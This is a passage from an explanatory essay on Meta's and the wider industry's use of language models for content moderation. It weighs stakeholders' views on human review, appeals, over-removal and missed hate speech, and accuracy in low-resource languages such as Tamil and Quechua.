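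The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcomed the plan's prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in low-resource languages (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also asked Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight whether people or software make the decisions. In October 2026 the Board opened an inquiry to produce guidance for the whole industry. For the inquiry, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for evidence on when to send cases to people, how appeals should work, how to test the systems and how they perform in low-resource languages. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's system, which may help it judge claims that outsiders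 can't check.

Everyone in this debate wants to keep some human review, but they disagree about how much. According to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, Meta expects people to keep a large role in higher-level decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and appeals about accounts, while AI takes over repetitive work such as reviewing graphic content. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry want automation to help moderators rather than replace them. They recommend that users be able to appeal any wrongful removal and add context, and that a person decide the appeal promptly. They also oppose laws that would in effect force platforms to automate.

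CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Board's inquiry that language models could free moderators to handle difficult cases. Its view is closer to Meta's than to the EFF's, but it also wants human oversight because coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hate look harmless.

The CDT studies support the EFF's view that people are needed to judge context, but the moderators they describe often lacked the right dialect, the right rules or enough time. An appeal to such a moderator could go wrong for the same reasons as the original decision. Replacing these moderators with software would spare them distressing work and might improve accuracy in some languages, but a service can't know whether accuracy would improve without comparing the software with properly supported native speakers.

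The parties also worry about different errors. The EFF emphasises over-removal. According to leaked Meta documents it cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77% of harmless Arabic posts. The same algorithms missed much of the hate speech they should have caught, so looser filtering alone would not have solved the problem. CyberWell worries more about missed hate, including from accounts with large followings. Meta expects AI to reduce both errors, but employees quoted by Harrison Dupré say it often removes posts that should stay.

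Users in the CDT studies complained of both missed abuse and wrongful removals in the same languages. All four language groups worried about hate speech and harassment, and Tamil and Quechua speakers were especially concerned about wrongful removals. CDT surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed many others, but their complaints can't show how often each error occurred.

A few models may come to cause these errors on many services at once. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* points out that most platforms adapt existing language models instead of building their own, so a bias from a model's original training can spread to every platform that uses it. It suggests smaller models built by local communities as an alternative. These perform comparably to larger models on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, but that isn't evidence that they can moderate abuse or withstand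 evasion.

The Santa Clara Principles, standards that the EFF endorses, would allow automated removal only where there is enough confidence in its quality and accuracy. If a service applied this rule to each language separately, software could remove English messages on its own, while a less accurate Tamil filter could only refer messages to a person. Tamil speakers would lose fewer legitimate posts, but abuse in Tamil would stay up longer. Hiding suspected violations until a moderator has read them would reduce that harm, provided a moderator who knows the dialect is available soon enough.
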